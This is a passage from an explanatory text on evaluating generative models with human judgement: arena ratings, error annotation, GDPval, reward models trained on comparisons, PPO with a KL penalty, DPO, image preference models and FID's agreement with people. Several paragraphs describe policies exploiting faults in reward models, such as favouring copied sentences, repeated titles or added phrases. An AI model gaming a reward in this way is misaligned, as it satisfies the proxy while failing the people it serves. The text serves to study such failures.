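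The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula and multiplies the scores by about 174 to put them on the Elo scale used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties. Ranking a new model requires no fixed test set or reference outputs, only enough comparisons with other models. Users also choose their own requests, whereas a laboratory has to guess what they will ask.

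A vote shows which answer a visitor preferred on the spot. Someone who asks about a drug interaction usually cannot check the two answers, and may choose the more confident one. The voters are also whoever visits the site, whereas Kraus and Kroll would want a sample of a particular product's users. A single rating can misrepresent even the people who voted. Suppose 60% of votes come from programmers, who prefer model A to model B four times in five, and 40% come from novelists, who prefer B just as strongly. A wins 56% of the votes and leads by about 42 rating points, so the models look nearly equal, although each group has a clear favourite. Separate rankings for different kinds of request would help with this problem, but not with developers tuning their models to win votes.

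### Error marking by professionals

An arena vote gives a developer little idea of what to fix. Ehud Reiter, who has built and tested text-generating programs for decades, argues that people who know the subject should be asked to find the errors in a text. In *Lets use error annotations to evaluate systems!* he describes how professional translators use MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) to evaluate machine translation. They give each error a category, such as "Accuracy/Omission" or "Fluency/Punctuation", and a severity, such as minor or major.

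Suppose a major error carries 5 penalty points and a minor one carries 1. Translation A has one major error and translation B has six minor ones, so A scores better, with 5 points to B's 6. For a medicine leaflet, a hospital might raise the penalty for a major error to 25, and B would then score better, with 6 points to A's 25. Nobody has to reread the translations, because only the weights change. Ratings can't be reweighted this way, because the annotator has already combined the errors into one number, with weights that nobody recorded.

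Reiter reports that Markus Freitag, a translation researcher who used MQM, thinks its scores predict how useful a translation is better than crowdworkers' ratings do. Similar schemes exist outside translation. Craig Thomson and Reiter asked people who knew basketball to mark errors in computer-written match reports, using categories such as "Name", "Number" and "Word". In a study by Francesco Moramarco, doctors marked errors in summaries of consultations and said which were critical. The number of errors correlated highly with the time it took to correct the summaries before they went into the patient's record. This is good evidence that the error counts measured something of practical importance, although it comes from one kind of document.

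Error marking shows what is wrong with an output and how serious it is. It works less well when an output has few errors but little merit. A short story can be free of mistakes and still bore readers, and it is hard to mark "boring" at a particular word. The method also depends on experts recognising errors, which is difficult when the text makes claims that would take them an hour to check.

### What users achieve with the output

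Reiter ranks expert error marking second to task-based evaluation, in which researchers give people the output and measure what they manage to do with it. He thinks evaluation should find out how well a system produces texts that are useful in real life, and that nothing can replace measuring this directly. In *There are many types of human evaluation!* he complains that colleagues hear "human evaluation" and think only of ratings and rankings.

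The program behind Moramarco's summaries, for example, was meant to save doctors time. They would check and edit each summary before saving it, so he compared how long they took to correct a generated summary with how long they took to write one themselves. Even a well-written summary fails this test if correcting it takes longer than writing one from scratch. Reiter's own examples include studies of whether generated text improved medical decisions, whether it made people drive more safely, and how many smokers quit after using a program meant to help them do so.

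Such studies are slow and expensive, and some raise ethical problems. A hospital cannot let doctors act on the output of an untested program to see whether patients get worse. Reiter also concedes that the result may give developers little idea of what to improve. If few smokers quit, the text may have been badly written, or even a good text may not be enough. Studying a system after its release can help show what needs improving. Reiter reports that when doctors began to use the note-writing program in their daily work, early findings showed that it did not help with some kinds of consultation, usually the more complex ones.

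Task-based evaluation measures how well people can use an output, without asking their opinion of it. It supports the advocates of human evaluation against BLEU, but it also supports their opponents' view of what an output is for. If doctors rated one program's summaries higher but corrected another's faster, a hospital that wanted to save time should buy the second program, and an automatic metric that had predicted this would have been a better guide than the doctors' ratings. A limerick or a birthday portrait, though, has no further task to test, so people's reactions are the result to measure.

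### GDPval: professionals judge models against their peers

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), named after gross domestic product, is an ambitious recent use of human judgement to evaluate professional work. Its 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, come from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average, and the result may be a spreadsheet, slides or a video as well as text.

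Other professionals from the same occupation ranked a model's work against the human expert's on a public subset of 220 tasks, without knowing which was which. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

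In September 2025 the best of seven models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI published the test even though a competitor came first, which makes it less likely that the company had built it to favour its own models. Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, and its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI did not state in the April announcement whether experts or its automated grader had judged the work. In the original study, the automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

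Counting ties in the model's favour makes parity look easier to reach than it is. If a model and a professional were equally good, and graders called a fifth of the comparisons ties, the model would win 40%, tie 20% and score 60%. A score just above 50% can therefore mean that the model loses more often than it wins. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% is high enough to avoid this problem, since the professional won only 15.1% of the comparisons outright.

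A comparison also doesn't show how bad a loss was. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to re-examine tasks that GPT-5 had lost. Their most common verdict was that the model's work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% "catastrophic", a category that covers failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of cases, they thought the model's work was better. An employer would care far more about a catastrophic failure than about an adequate memo that lost to a good one, but a win rate counts both simply as losses. Marking errors by severity would distinguish between them.

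Appearance may have influenced the graders too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on slides but only 14% on plain text, and suggests that graders preferred some of its work for the neat layout rather than the content. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the tasks differ as well as the formats, so the gap could have another cause. They found that GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when they told it to check its files for errors and bad formatting and gave it better tools. A cleaner test would give graders the same content twice, once as plain text and once laid out. Even then, a preference for good layout would be a bias only if the client did not care about layout, and clients who order slides usually do.

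### From comparisons to whole jobs

GDPval's graders judge finished work, and the model gets everything it needs to produce that work in a single request. Professionals spend much of their day finding out what the client wants and where the figures are. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, leaving out such guidance, GPT-5 did worse. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis made the same objection when it released a rival test, GDPx, in November 2026. In one GDPx task, the model has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company for the facts it needs. The best model completed 12% of the work across eleven fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. A completion rate and a preference rate measure different things, so the 12% does not refute the 84.9%, but it does show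 that a model can win most comparisons on well-specified tasks and still be unable to do the rest of the job.

OpenAI has also moved to longer assignments. Its internal GDPval v2 uses projects from consulting, finance and design, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A gain like this shows that the new model is better than the old one, but not whether either is as good as a professional.

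OpenAI let users set the standard in advance for a benchmark of everyday tasks. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes a survey of around 4,000 people about what they wanted help with. About 100 users then wrote down tasks, the personal details they would give the model, and a rubric, or list of criteria, for deciding whether it had succeeded. These users had to show that they knew what a right answer looked like. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. This method comes close to what Kraus and Kroll ask for, since the criteria come from people who would use the output. Like BLEU's references, a rubric saves labour because it can be reused for every later model, but a good answer that its writer did not foresee earns no credit.

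## The case for training on human judgement

Developers use rankings, error marks and rubrics to evaluate finished models. To train a text generator, they usually have it imitate human-written examples by predicting each next word. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) argue that imitation is the wrong target. Working at OpenAI, they wanted a model to write summaries that people would judge to be good, so they trained it on people's judgements of its summaries.

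One objection to training a model to imitate human-written text is that imitation treats grave and trivial errors alike. At each position in a reference output, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word the human writer used. Suppose the reference is "police killed the gunman", and after "police killed the" the model assigns "gunman" a probability of 30%. The loss is $-\ln 0.3$, or about 1.2. If the other 70% went to "shooter", the model's summaries would be fine. If it went to "hostage", most of them would falsely report that police killed the hostage, but the loss would still be 1.2.

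A model trained to imitate examples also copies their faults. Stiennon and colleagues found such faults in a popular collection of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where the reference summaries are the "highlights" that the news sites printed with each story. Annotators preferred the first three sentences of the article to the highlights. In 13 of 20 cases that the researchers examined where this preference was strong, the highlights left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who had already seen the headline. In 10 of the 20, they contained information that was not in the article. A model that imitated the highlights perfectly would have the same faults. ROUGE, which Stiennon and colleagues call a rough proxy for quality, would not expose them, because it scores a summary by its overlap with those same highlights.

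### Training on BLEU and ROUGE

Researchers looking for an alternative to imitation first used metrics. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) pointed out that a model always continues human text in training but continues its own in use, so one odd word can lead to another. Developers also judged the finished text by BLEU or ROUGE, which were not used in training. Ranzato and colleagues therefore trained their models directly on these metrics.

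Ordinary training could not optimise BLEU directly. It works by calculating how a tiny change in each of the model's internal values would change the score, but BLEU counts matching words, and a tiny change usually leaves the count unchanged. Reinforcement learning avoids this calculation because it needs only the score of each finished text. But it fails if the model starts out writing at random, because with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{80}$ possible texts of 20 words, and almost all are gibberish. Ranzato and colleagues therefore started with a model that had learned by imitation and gradually moved it to the new objective. They reported better results than several strong alternatives in summarisation, translation and image captioning.

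A higher score on the metric used for training does not show that people would like the texts more. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that training an English-to-French system on BLEU raised its score from 40.35 to 41.16. People who rated 500 of its translations gave them an average of 4.46 before this training and 4.44 after it, compared with 4.82 for human translations. The researchers suggested that the sample might be too small, that the gain in BLEU might be too slight for people to notice, or that BLEU might not match what people value. Because of these doubts, they left the method out of their experiments on Google's production data.

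In summarisation the effect was large enough to be clear. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compares three versions of one model. The first learned by imitation, the second went on to train on ROUGE alone, and the third trained on a weighted sum of the two objectives. Five people rated each version's summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 10:

| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
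|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained on ROUGE alone had the best ROUGE score and the least readable summaries. One of them, about a Formula 1 race, scored 50 although it ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." The version trained on both ROUGE and imitation summarized the same article in complete sentences but scored only 44. The last row of the table gives some support for metrics, since people judged the summaries better when ROUGE was added to imitation, but this held only while the imitation objective kept the language normal.

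### Learning the reward from people

If ROUGE is a poor reward, researchers can try to learn a better one from human ratings. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) did this with an existing set of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Five crowdworkers had rated each summary, and the researchers trained a neural network to predict the average rating from the article and the summary. The network needs no reference summary, so it can score summaries of articles that nobody has summarised before.

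Böhm and colleagues trained the network either to reproduce the ratings or only to put each pair of summaries in the right order. The second method generally worked better. They explain that a reward is subject to looser requirements than an evaluation metric in some respects, because it can be specific to one task and mainly needs to separate the best summaries from the mediocre ones. Human raters agreed with only about 40% of ROUGE's selections of good summaries, compared with 56% of the learned reward's.

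They then used the learned reward in place of ROUGE to train an existing summariser, which selects sentences from an article and rephrases them. Three people rated the results on 20 articles. The version trained on ROUGE averaged 1.75 out of 3 and the version trained on the learned reward averaged 2.20. People rated the second version higher on 75% of the articles, although its ROUGE-1 score was lower, at 39.2 against 40.9. Little apart from the reward differed between the two versions, so the comparison is fairly clean, but 20 articles is a small test. In a second experiment, with 30 articles, a different summariser trained on the learned reward beat two systems trained on ROUGE. That result is weaker evidence about the reward, because the systems themselves differed and the researchers had also given their summariser a bonus for choosing sentences from the start of the article.

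Translation researchers later tried something similar with BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) reports that training on BLEURT lowered BLEU in three of four language pairs, with a large drop in Japanese–English from 28.81 to 20.75. Human annotators, however, found that the new translations left out less of the meaning. They found no significant gain in fluency, and the gains in adequacy were uneven.

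*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a large general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-2. Annotators chose the best of four outputs instead of giving ratings, because people had found it hard to score consistently on a fine scale. In one task, the model continued passages from books in a cheerful style. After it was trained on 5,000 choices, its continuations beat those of the original model in 88% of comparisons. In 77% of comparisons, they also beat those of a version trained on the scores of an automatic classifier that distinguished positive from negative product reviews. The classifier's scores were a reasonable substitute for judgements of cheerfulness, but cheerful fiction differs considerably from positive product reviews.

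Their summaries were less successful. After training on 60,000 choices, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source and skip irrelevant introductions. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written references, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. The policy had learned what the annotators rewarded, which differed somewhat from what the researchers wanted. The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four summaries about 60% of the time, but with the annotators only 46% of the time.

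### How a reward model is trained

Stiennon and colleagues used the same method but collected the judgements more carefully. They trained annotators, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly checked that their choices matched the researchers' own. They used posts from the discussion site Reddit, where people often add a short summary of their post labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read").

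The method has three steps, which researchers can repeat. First, they collect comparisons by taking summaries of each post from several sources, including the current policy, earlier models and the post's author, and asking annotators to choose the better of two.

The second step is to fit the reward model. It starts as a copy of a language model that already writes summaries, with a new final layer that produces a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of summary $y$ for post $x$. Training minimises the loss

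$$\text{loss}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the summary that the annotator chose, $y_l$ is the one the annotator rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all recorded comparisons. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

Suppose the reward model scores summary A at 2 and summary B at 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, or 1.31, and training changes the scores much more. A model that gave both summaries the same score would have a loss of 0.69 whichever the annotator chose.

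When annotators disagree, the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the two scores. If 73% of them prefer A, a gap of 1 gives an average loss of 0.58. A gap of 3 would predict that 95% prefer A, and the 27% who choose B would raise the average loss to 0.86. The scores can therefore reflect how divided people are, information that Kraus and Kroll want to keep. But this requires several judgements on each pair or many similar pairs, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one judgement per pair.

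In the third step, the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring summaries more probable. The reward also includes a penalty:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy generates summary $y$ for post $x$, and $\rho(y|x)$ is the same probability for the original model that the policy started from. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence between the two models, and $\beta$, which was 0.05 in the main experiments, sets the weight of the penalty. If the policy became 1,000 times as likely as the original model to generate a certain summary, the penalty for that summary would be $0.05 \times \ln 1000$, or about 0.35.

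The best possible policy under this reward has a simple form. It multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Take a post with only three possible summaries:

| Summary | Score | Original probability | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 28% | under 0.1% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 38% | 2% |
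| C | 2 | 10% | 34% | 98% |

With a large $\beta$ the policy shifts towards the better summaries but still writes all three, while with a small $\beta$ it writes almost only C. The penalty preserves some variety. It also keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. In the cheerful-style task, Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The imitation objective did much the same for the summariser trained on ROUGE.

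### The Reddit experiment

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries. To test a model, they asked annotators to choose between its summary of a post and the one written by the post's author. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) won 61% of the time after training on human judgement. A model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the human summaries won 43% of the time, so annotators still preferred the human summaries more often.

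A policy with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Annotators also rated its summaries for accuracy, coherence, coverage of the important points and overall quality. It beat the imitation models on all four, most clearly on coverage. Annotators gave the top overall mark, 7 out of 7, to 45% of its summaries, 23% of those written by the posts' authors and 20% of those from an imitation model of the same size.

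The summaries might have better coverage only because they are longer. The researchers had tried to limit differences in length by using only posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words), but their policies learned to write near the upper end of that range. To correct for this, they fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which policies had written the summaries and how their lengths compared, then used it to calculate the preference at equal length. The correction lowered the preference for the larger policy's summaries over the reference summaries by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%, so length explains part of the gain but not most of it.

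They also gave the policies news articles, which had played no part in the training on human judgement. Annotators rated the summaries from 1 to 7:

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| Imitation of news highlights | 300 | 5.40 |
| Training on human judgement of Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
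| Imitation of Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |

The last three rows are models of the same size. The policy trained on judgements of Reddit summaries came close to the model trained on news highlights, with summaries little more than half as long. It had apparently learned something about summaries in general, as well as what people like in summaries of relationship problems, the subject of about two-thirds of the Reddit posts. Copying the start of the article, shown in the first row, easily beat all the other methods, though with much longer summaries.

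A difference in the training data weakens the comparison with imitation. The imitation models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free, while the judgements took thousands of hours of paid work. The researchers considered paying the same annotators to write excellent summaries for a model to imitate, but decided that it would cost too much, so the experiment does not show whether judging summaries is a better use of an annotator's time than writing them. Stiennon and colleagues expect judgements to have the advantage where good examples take great skill or time to produce, as with symphonies, which a listener can compare without being able to write one.

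The other weakness is that the final judges came from the same trained workforce that supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues had warned that such a test shows only that the policy satisfies these annotators, whatever odd habits they have. In the Reddit experiment, the annotators agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. This makes odd habits less likely, but it also means the policy learned what a small group at OpenAI considered a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues accept this for summaries, but where people disagree about the right behaviour, they think researchers should recruit annotators from the groups the model will affect.

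### ROUGE against the reward model

The same researchers tested whether the reward model was a better target than ROUGE. They took pairs of summaries by the same model and checked how often each score picked the one that annotators preferred. For pairs from the imitation models, ROUGE was right about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For pairs from the policy trained on human judgement, ROUGE was right about 50% of the time and the reward model 62%. ROUGE was therefore no better than guessing at telling good summaries from better ones, which a training signal has to do once a model is competent.

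Stiennon and colleagues also used each score to select summaries. In best-of-N selection, a model writes $N$ summaries of a post and a program keeps the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, so it is a simple way to see how optimising a score affects the summaries. They went up to 2,048 summaries per post and asked annotators to judge the ones selected. With ROUGE, quality stopped improving sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model, although optimising either score too hard eventually made the summaries worse.

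Tests with altered summaries suggest why the reward model did better. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person acted, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. Counts of two-word sequences can miss this error, as Lin's example of the gunman and the police shows. But when an annotator had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version about 76% of the time, while the reward model gave it the higher score in less than two-thirds of cases. Because people tend to like longer summaries, the model had learned to favour them too strongly.

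### Preference models for images

Image generators learn from captioned images, and they often fail to draw what the user asked for. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, used human judgement to correct this in Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. They had it draw about 27,000 images from simple requests specifying a number, a colour or a background, such as two green dogs on a table. Annotators marked each image "good" or "bad" depending on whether it matched the request. The annotators marked 70% of the images good when the request specified a colour, but only 34% when it specified a number.

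The reward model learned to predict these marks. To get more out of each mark, the researchers also gave it images that annotators had called good, each with the real request and several false ones, and trained it to score the real request highest. For a picture of a red dog, the false requests might include "blue dog" and "green dog". The researchers then trained the generator on its own images, giving more weight to those with higher scores, which is simpler than reinforcement learning. A second term in the loss kept training the generator on images from its original training data. This kept its pictures natural, much as the KL penalty does for text.

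In tests with 120 requests, nine people compared each set of images with one from the original generator. Lee and colleagues report that the match between images and requests improved by up to 47%, but the images were slightly less realistic. The loss of realism is unsurprising, because the annotators had judged only whether the image matched the request. Lee and colleagues found that the damage could be severe without the second term and other precautions.

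Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, also wanted to capture what people find attractive. They collected judgements from the records of a public chat channel where people used Stable Diffusion. A user typed a request, received several images, usually four, and sent one back for refinement. The researchers treated that image as the user's favourite, which gave them 25,205 choices from 2,659 people without employing annotators. The users had written the requests themselves, so they knew what they wanted, but they may have sent an image back only because it looked the most promising to work on.

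They retrained CLIP, the network behind CLIPScore, on these choices so that a request's vector would be closer to the chosen image's vector than to those of the rejected images. The resulting Human Preference Score (HPS) is 100 times the cosine of the angle between the request's vector and an image's vector. It identified the user's choice 43.5% of the time, compared with about 33% for the original CLIP and 26% for guessing. Human judges managed 42%, so there may have been little room to improve without knowing the individual user.

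Wu and colleagues used HPS to sort a large collection of generated images into preferred and non-preferred ones, rather than as a reward in the usual sense. They put the words "Weird image." in front of the captions of the non-preferred images and trained Stable Diffusion on the mixture, so that the generator learned to associate those words with such images. When a user later asks for a picture, the program steers the generator away from whatever fits the words. The researchers report that users preferred the results, which had fewer of the tangled limbs and odd faces common in generated pictures.

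Two other projects from 2023 collected human judgements to train reward models. For ImageReward, trained annotators rated and ranked images made from the same request. Its developers also found a way to adjust the generator without the trial and error of reinforcement learning. Unlike text, an image consists of numbers that can change by tiny amounts, so a program can calculate how each change would affect the reward model's score and adjust the generator accordingly. Pick-a-Pic used a website where visitors typed their own requests and chose between two images. These choices were used to train a reward model called PickScore.

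By 2025, researchers were using PickScore and versions of HPS as rewards in reinforcement learning for image generators. HPSv3, released that year, is built on a vision-language model instead of CLIP. Its dataset has more than one million comparisons, covering real photographs as well as images from many generators. The model also estimates the uncertainty of each score, so doubtful annotations have less influence on training.

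Video needs more than one kind of judgement, because a clip can have beautiful frames in which people glide instead of walking. VideoReward, also from 2025, therefore scores the look of the picture, the quality of the motion and the match with the request separately. Developers can weight these scores differently, as they can with marked errors in a translation. For MusicRL, presented in 2024, Google researchers trained a music generator partly on 300,000 choices that users made between two clips for the same request.

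### Direct preference optimisation

A separate reward model and a round of reinforcement learning are a lot of machinery. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University showed that developers could do without both. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the formula for the best policy given earlier. If the scores determine the best policy, the policy must also reveal the scores. Solving the formula for the score gives

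$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. It is very hard to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible output. But it is the same for all outputs to one request, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

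$$\text{loss}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\rho(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\rho(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Training starts with $\pi$ equal to $\rho$, so both logarithms are 0, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, and training doubles the probability of the output the annotator chose and halves the probability of the rejected one. The difference between the logarithms is then $\ln 2 - \ln 0.5$, or 1.39. Multiplying this by $\beta$ gives 0.69, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 67% and a loss of 0.41. Developers can minimise this loss with the same methods they use for imitation. A version for image generators followed within months.

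The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If training halved the chosen output's probability and cut the rejected one's to an eighth of its original value, the loss would also be 0.41, although the policy would be less likely to write the output the annotator liked. The lost probability would go to other outputs, which nobody had compared.

In its basic form, DPO also learns only from outputs that people have already compared, whereas a reward model can score new outputs as the policy improves. Training only on old comparisons can produce worse results. Ziegler and colleagues trained one summariser on comparisons of the original model's outputs only, and another on comparisons they kept collecting as the policy changed. Annotators preferred the second 71% of the time on the Reddit posts, but collecting new comparisons made no difference on the simpler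 style tasks. Both summarisers used reward models, so the result is indirect evidence about DPO. Developers using DPO can also collect new comparisons and run it again.

### What "directly" leaves out

All these methods rely on predictions of human preferences, though researchers often describe them as training directly on the preferences themselves. In the Reddit experiment, PPO ran for a million episodes, and in each one the policy generated a summary and a reward model scored it by predicting what an annotator would have said. Annotators had made fewer than 65,000 comparisons and scored none of those summaries. The reward model is therefore a proxy for human judgement, as ROUGE is. DPO has no separate reward model, but the policy still has to generalise from a limited set of comparisons to outputs that nobody has judged.

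A reward model's predictions can be wrong in ways that no annotator would be. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored a post's title written twice higher than the same title written once about 42% of the time. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary of an embarrassing story often raised the smaller model's score. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so the phrase often belongs in a summary, but these stories came from a forum where people do not ask for advice.

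Advocates of training on human judgement can reply that they have a better proxy and can repair it. If a policy starts to exploit a fault in the reward model, annotators can compare the new outputs and the developers can retrain the model on the results. ROUGE cannot be repaired this way, because its formula stays the same however many people object to the summaries it scores highly. The repair only works for faults that annotators notice. If they prefer a fluent medicine leaflet with the wrong dose to a clumsy but correct one, more of their judgements will train the reward model to repeat the mistake.

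## How far automatic metrics agree with people

In the Reddit experiment, ROUGE was no better than chance at picking the summary that annotators preferred when both summaries came from a well-trained policy. Defenders of metrics can argue that ROUGE is an old formula, that summaries are unusually hard to score, and that a metric only has to rank whole models correctly. Researchers have tested such arguments by asking people to judge the outputs of many models and measuring how closely the metrics match those judgements. Across images, text and code, agreement ranges from almost perfect to none.

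### FID and the human error rate

For generated faces, FID showed almost no agreement with HYPE, a test by Zhou and colleagues in which people judge whether images are real or fake. Across six sets of faces, the rank correlation between FID and the human error rate was −0.029. Perfect agreement would be −1, because a good model has a low FID and a high human error rate.

However, six scores show very little, because a correlation near 0 in a sample that small is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.8. Four of the scores also came from small celebrity pictures and two from large portraits, and FIDs measured against different real images are not comparable. The near-zero correlation is mostly due to one model, truncated StyleGAN, which had the best human score on the celebrity pictures but by far the worst FID, 131.7. The other five scores give a correlation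 of −0.8. Truncation worsens FID, but by less than 10 points on the large portraits, so it probably doesn't explain a score of 131.7.

Zhou and colleagues also tested generators on five kinds of object, from lemons to French horns. The correlation between FID and human error was −0.28 overall, −0.30 for the generator SN-GAN and −0.07 for BigGAN. They conclude that a metric's agreement with people varies with the model and the task. This is plausible, but the correlations for the two generators were calculated from only a few scores, five for SN-GAN and ten for BigGAN.

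Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger version of the same test in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. Over 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses on images from 41 models. Thirteen models were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs of objects and animals, and eleven on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Nine generated faces and eight generated bedrooms. The researchers compared the participants' error rates with 17 metrics.

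On CIFAR-10, FID followed the human error rate closely. On the three collections of larger images, no common metric that used the Inception network correlated strongly with the human error rate. Much of the discrepancy came from differences between generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. A GAN, such as StyleGAN, learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. On every collection except the faces, people mistook diffusion models' images for real significantly more often than GANs' images, yet the GANs often had the better FID.

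### Replacing the Inception network

Stein and colleagues blame the Inception features that FID uses. Inception learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories, which do not include human faces. In their heat maps, the parts of an image that most affected FID usually lay outside the face in portraits and covered a single object in bedrooms. A newer classifier trained on more images and categories had the same fault, so Inception's age does not explain it.

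The formula for FID works with features from any network. Stein and colleagues kept the formula but replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on a large and varied collection of images without category labels. In the heat maps, the DINOv2 version responded to the structure of the whole scene as well as the main objects. Changing the formula mattered much less than changing the network, since the Fréchet distance and two related distances ranked the models in nearly the same order when they used the same network.

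Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, calculated how well several metrics correlate with these human error rates. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, and −1 is ideal:

| Images | Models | FID | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | −0.96* | −0.98* | −0.77* |
| ImageNet | 11 | 0.37 | −0.76* | −0.69* |
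| Bedrooms | 7 | −0.11 | −0.94* | −0.96* |
| Faces | 9 | −0.59 | −0.50 | −0.90* |

On ImageNet, FID correlated slightly with human judgement, but in the wrong direction. Replacing the network that extracts the image features was enough to produce a fairly strong correlation in the right direction. The change didn't help on faces. Only one of the nine face models was a diffusion model, so the faces were a poor test of whether a metric scores diffusion models fairly.

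### Could variety explain the disagreement?

FID could still be right, because it also depends on variety, which the participants could not judge from single images. If diffusion models produced realistic images with little variety, a worse FID would be justified, as it is for truncated StyleGAN.

Stein and colleagues tested whether a lack of variety explained the diffusion models' poor FID on ImageNet. They used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains, and calculated it separately for each category because a generator that repeated one dog and one fire engine would still seem varied if the categories were mixed. GigaGAN, a GAN, was much further from the variety of the real photographs than most diffusion models were, yet it had a better FID than they did. A lack of variety therefore can't explain the diffusion models' poor scores. One weakness of the test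 is that the researchers measured variety with DINOv2 features, which they also recommend for the new metric.

Stein and colleagues also compared the diffusion model DiT with and without strong guidance, a setting that makes its images more typical of the requested category. People mistook more of the guided images for real, but those images varied less within each category. The DINOv2 distance got worse with guidance, as it should if it accounts for variety. But the guided model still scored very well, and they concede that the distance gives more weight to realism than to variety.

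People might also mistake unusual photographs for fakes, which would put a varied generator at a disadvantage in the human test. An average of 13 people had judged each real photograph, and the researchers found no sign that people misclassified rare ones more often.

### Later work on the same judgements

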